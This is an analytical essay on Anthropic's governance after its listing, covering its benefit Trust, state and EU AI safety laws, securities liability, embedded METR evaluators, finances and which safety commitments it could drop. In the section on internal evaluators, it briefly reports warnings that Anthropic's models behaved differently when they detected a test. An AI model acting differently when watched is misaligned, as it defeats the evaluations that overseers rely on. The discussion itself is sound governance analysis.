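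Almost no outside shareholders could defend the Trust in court. To enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep that much until the case ends. At Anthropic's current size, such a stake would be worth something like $100 billion. Shareholders can sue fairly cheaply over the duty to balance interests, but that duty is weak compared with the Trust.

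The history of Ben & Jerry's offers one reason not to make the Trust stronger. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. That board's political positions later led seven American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and called the arrangement "ill-considered". Anthropic's trustees can also be wrong, and they would be hard to remove if they were. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some way to dissolve the Trust, but it doesn't show that the people with the most money at stake should hold that power.

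### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Several critics think the Trust will matter little now that Anthropic is public. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes their comments to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said he did not have "strong hopes" for the Trust because it makes no day-to-day decisions. A former Anthropic employee doubted that it "has any meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thought the real constraint on the founders and the Trust would be "the fact that Anthropic needs money".

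Chaudhry's point is weaker than it seems, because boards of directors don't make day-to-day decisions either. Boards matter mainly because they can dismiss the chief executive, and the Trust can replace most of Anthropic's board. That power is useful in a crisis, but it is too crude to settle an argument about whether a model needs two more months of testing.

A board's legal power could fail even in a crisis. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days. The episode shows how little a board can do if its staff won't stay. It is a poor test of whether staff would defy a board over safety, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had caused the firing.

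NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $23 billion on paper. They were shareholders before the listing, but they now see a price every day and can sell more easily. Roberto Tallarita, who studied the Business Roundtable pledge with Bebchuk, told NPR that in a fight over safety the founders and employees might "ally against the trustee". Public investors could help cause such a fight by selling their shares, even without any votes. This seems the most plausible way for the listing to weaken Anthropic's commitments.

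Dario Amodei answered the critics on the day of the listing. He promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could still control them. He said commercial and political pressure would not change this, and that the listing had strengthened the company's finances and its resolve.

Amodei's promise goes further than the RSP, which requires Anthropic to delay only in two narrow situations. It also goes further than the prospectus, where Mowshowitz found that Anthropic treats slowing down as something for the whole industry. Nothing obliges Amodei to keep his promise, but eleven days later Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models, which is better evidence of its willingness to slow down than the speech. The founders' control probably made that easier, since investors could not have voted them out for it. The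 length of the pause will be stronger evidence, because the losses from a pause grow with time.

### Google's founders had control too

Google also told investors in 2004 that they would have little influence. It sold shares with one vote each to the public, while Larry Page, Sergey Brin and other insiders held shares with ten. Page and Brin wrote in their founders' letter that this structure would let the company think long term. They declined to forecast quarterly earnings so that managers would not chase short-term targets.

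| Safeguard | Google at its 2004 listing | Anthropic at its 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founder control | Ten votes for each insider share, so control depended on owning stock | One share with 50.1% of votes, however little stock the founders own |
| Founders' letter | Promised to forgo some short-term gains | Described holding back a model and "forgoing substantial revenue" |
| Legal duty to weigh the public benefit | None | Yes |
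| Independent body that elects directors | None | The Trust elects four of seven |
| Money set aside for public benefit | About 1% of equity and profits | 5% of shares, with more at the board's discretion |

Anthropic's arrangement lets its founders give their wealth away without losing control, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company's charitable fund is less independent than a typical foundation. As Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains, Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and the board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half.

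When Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, its founders, Page and Brin, still held just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Outside shareholders therefore could not have forced the deletion. The founders could have stopped it, but there is no public sign that they tried. The voting structure protected Google's managers from impatient investors but did not protect the public when the managers themselves changed their minds.

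Anthropic faced the same problem while it was still private. Its leaders dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, when the Trust was already in place. This suggests the listing matters less than many critics suppose. Unlike Google, Anthropic has a group of outsiders, the Trust, who could replace most of the board if the founders went badly wrong, but nobody knows yet whether they would.

### What the law requires of a published policy

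California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids them from making materially misleading statements about how well they follow it. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The law therefore punishes a company for departing from its current policy, but not for rewriting the policy first. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law may not even apply to the RSP, because Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with it and treats the RSP as voluntary. The maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny for Anthropic, which takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes at the rate given in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3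 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation if California's attorney general accused it of breaking its own safety rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. Anthropic and Google have both signed the safety chapter of the code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. A company can withdraw from the code, but it must then show regulators that it meets the Act's requirements another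 way.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. However, companies still propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, and the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

None of these laws protects the kind of pledge that Google deleted. The two state laws deal with catastrophic risks, and the AI Act excludes military uses. Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were the most expensive for it to defend, also fall outside these laws and so have the least legal support.

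### Liability for what Anthropic told investors

American securities law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements about important facts in the registration statement for a share offering, even if nobody meant to deceive. Anthropic's founders write in their prospectus letter that they held back the company's most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards. If that were false, investors who bought the shares and lost money could sue. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vaguer claims, such as a commitment to responsibility, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

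This liability does little to protect safety commitments. It covers whether statements were true at the time of the offering, so Anthropic could sincerely describe a policy in November and abandon it in December without becoming liable. Shareholders can also recover only their losses, so they would have no claim if Anthropic broke a safety promise and its share price rose. Anthropic further protected itself by warning investors that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate.

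Even so, the threat of lawsuits can lead companies to disclose more. Liability for omissions probably encouraged Anthropic to disclose in its amended filings that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to keep filing regular reports and will face similar pressure to disclose in them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Gadinis thinks Anthropic is good at writing rules and explaining its decisions but weaker at monitoring its failures. He cites its warnings to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may understand its own processes less well as Claude writes most of its code. He adds that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew of the problem well before outsiders did.

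Anthropic's most promising answer is to give some outsiders inside access. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. They can publish what they find, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because the examiners' agency can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its objections. No law requires Anthropic to let METR stay. Redactions can also remove a great deal, as they did in METR's November study of Anthropic's research. But people who work inside a company can notice things that nobody would think to put in a report, such as a test that staff quietly dropped. Their presence therefore raises q, the chance in the reputation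 condition that someone notices a breach, for conduct that outsiders otherwise cannot see. This makes their presence the safeguard most likely to change what Anthropic does from week to week, as long as Anthropic lets them stay.

### The bills that Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, because it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing. Its net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that to non-cash accounting charges.

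Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards test whether the company could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic could, since by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, so that money would have covered more than seven quarters at that rate with no revenue. Delaying one model would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones.

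The longer-term commitments are more worrying, because Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or its suppliers agree to new terms. Some of its funding also depends on growth. Google, a rival and an investor, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a period of breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter.

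Lipton's remark about money is therefore more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. Anthropic can easily afford to hold back a model for a few months. If it stopped developing stronger models for several years while its rivals continued, it might not be able to pay for the computing it had already ordered. Its leaders took on those obligations voluntarily, which made their most demanding safety promises harder to keep.

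### What Anthropic could drop by its own decision

Anthropic's management and board could drop or weaken these commitments without anyone else's consent:

- the RSP, including its two remaining promises to delay and its Risk Reports, after consulting the Trust
- the pause in releasing new advanced models
- the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, in any future contract
- METR's access to the company
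- its pledge to keep Claude free of advertising
- further contributions of shares to the Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic could not drop these by its own decision:

- its public benefit purpose and the duty to balance interests, which it could remove only with a shareholder vote
- the Trust's right to elect most of the board, which would require all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders
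- publishing a safety framework and complying with the current version, as long as California's law applies to it
- assessing and reducing serious risks from the models it offers in the European Union
- telling investors the truth about important facts in its filings
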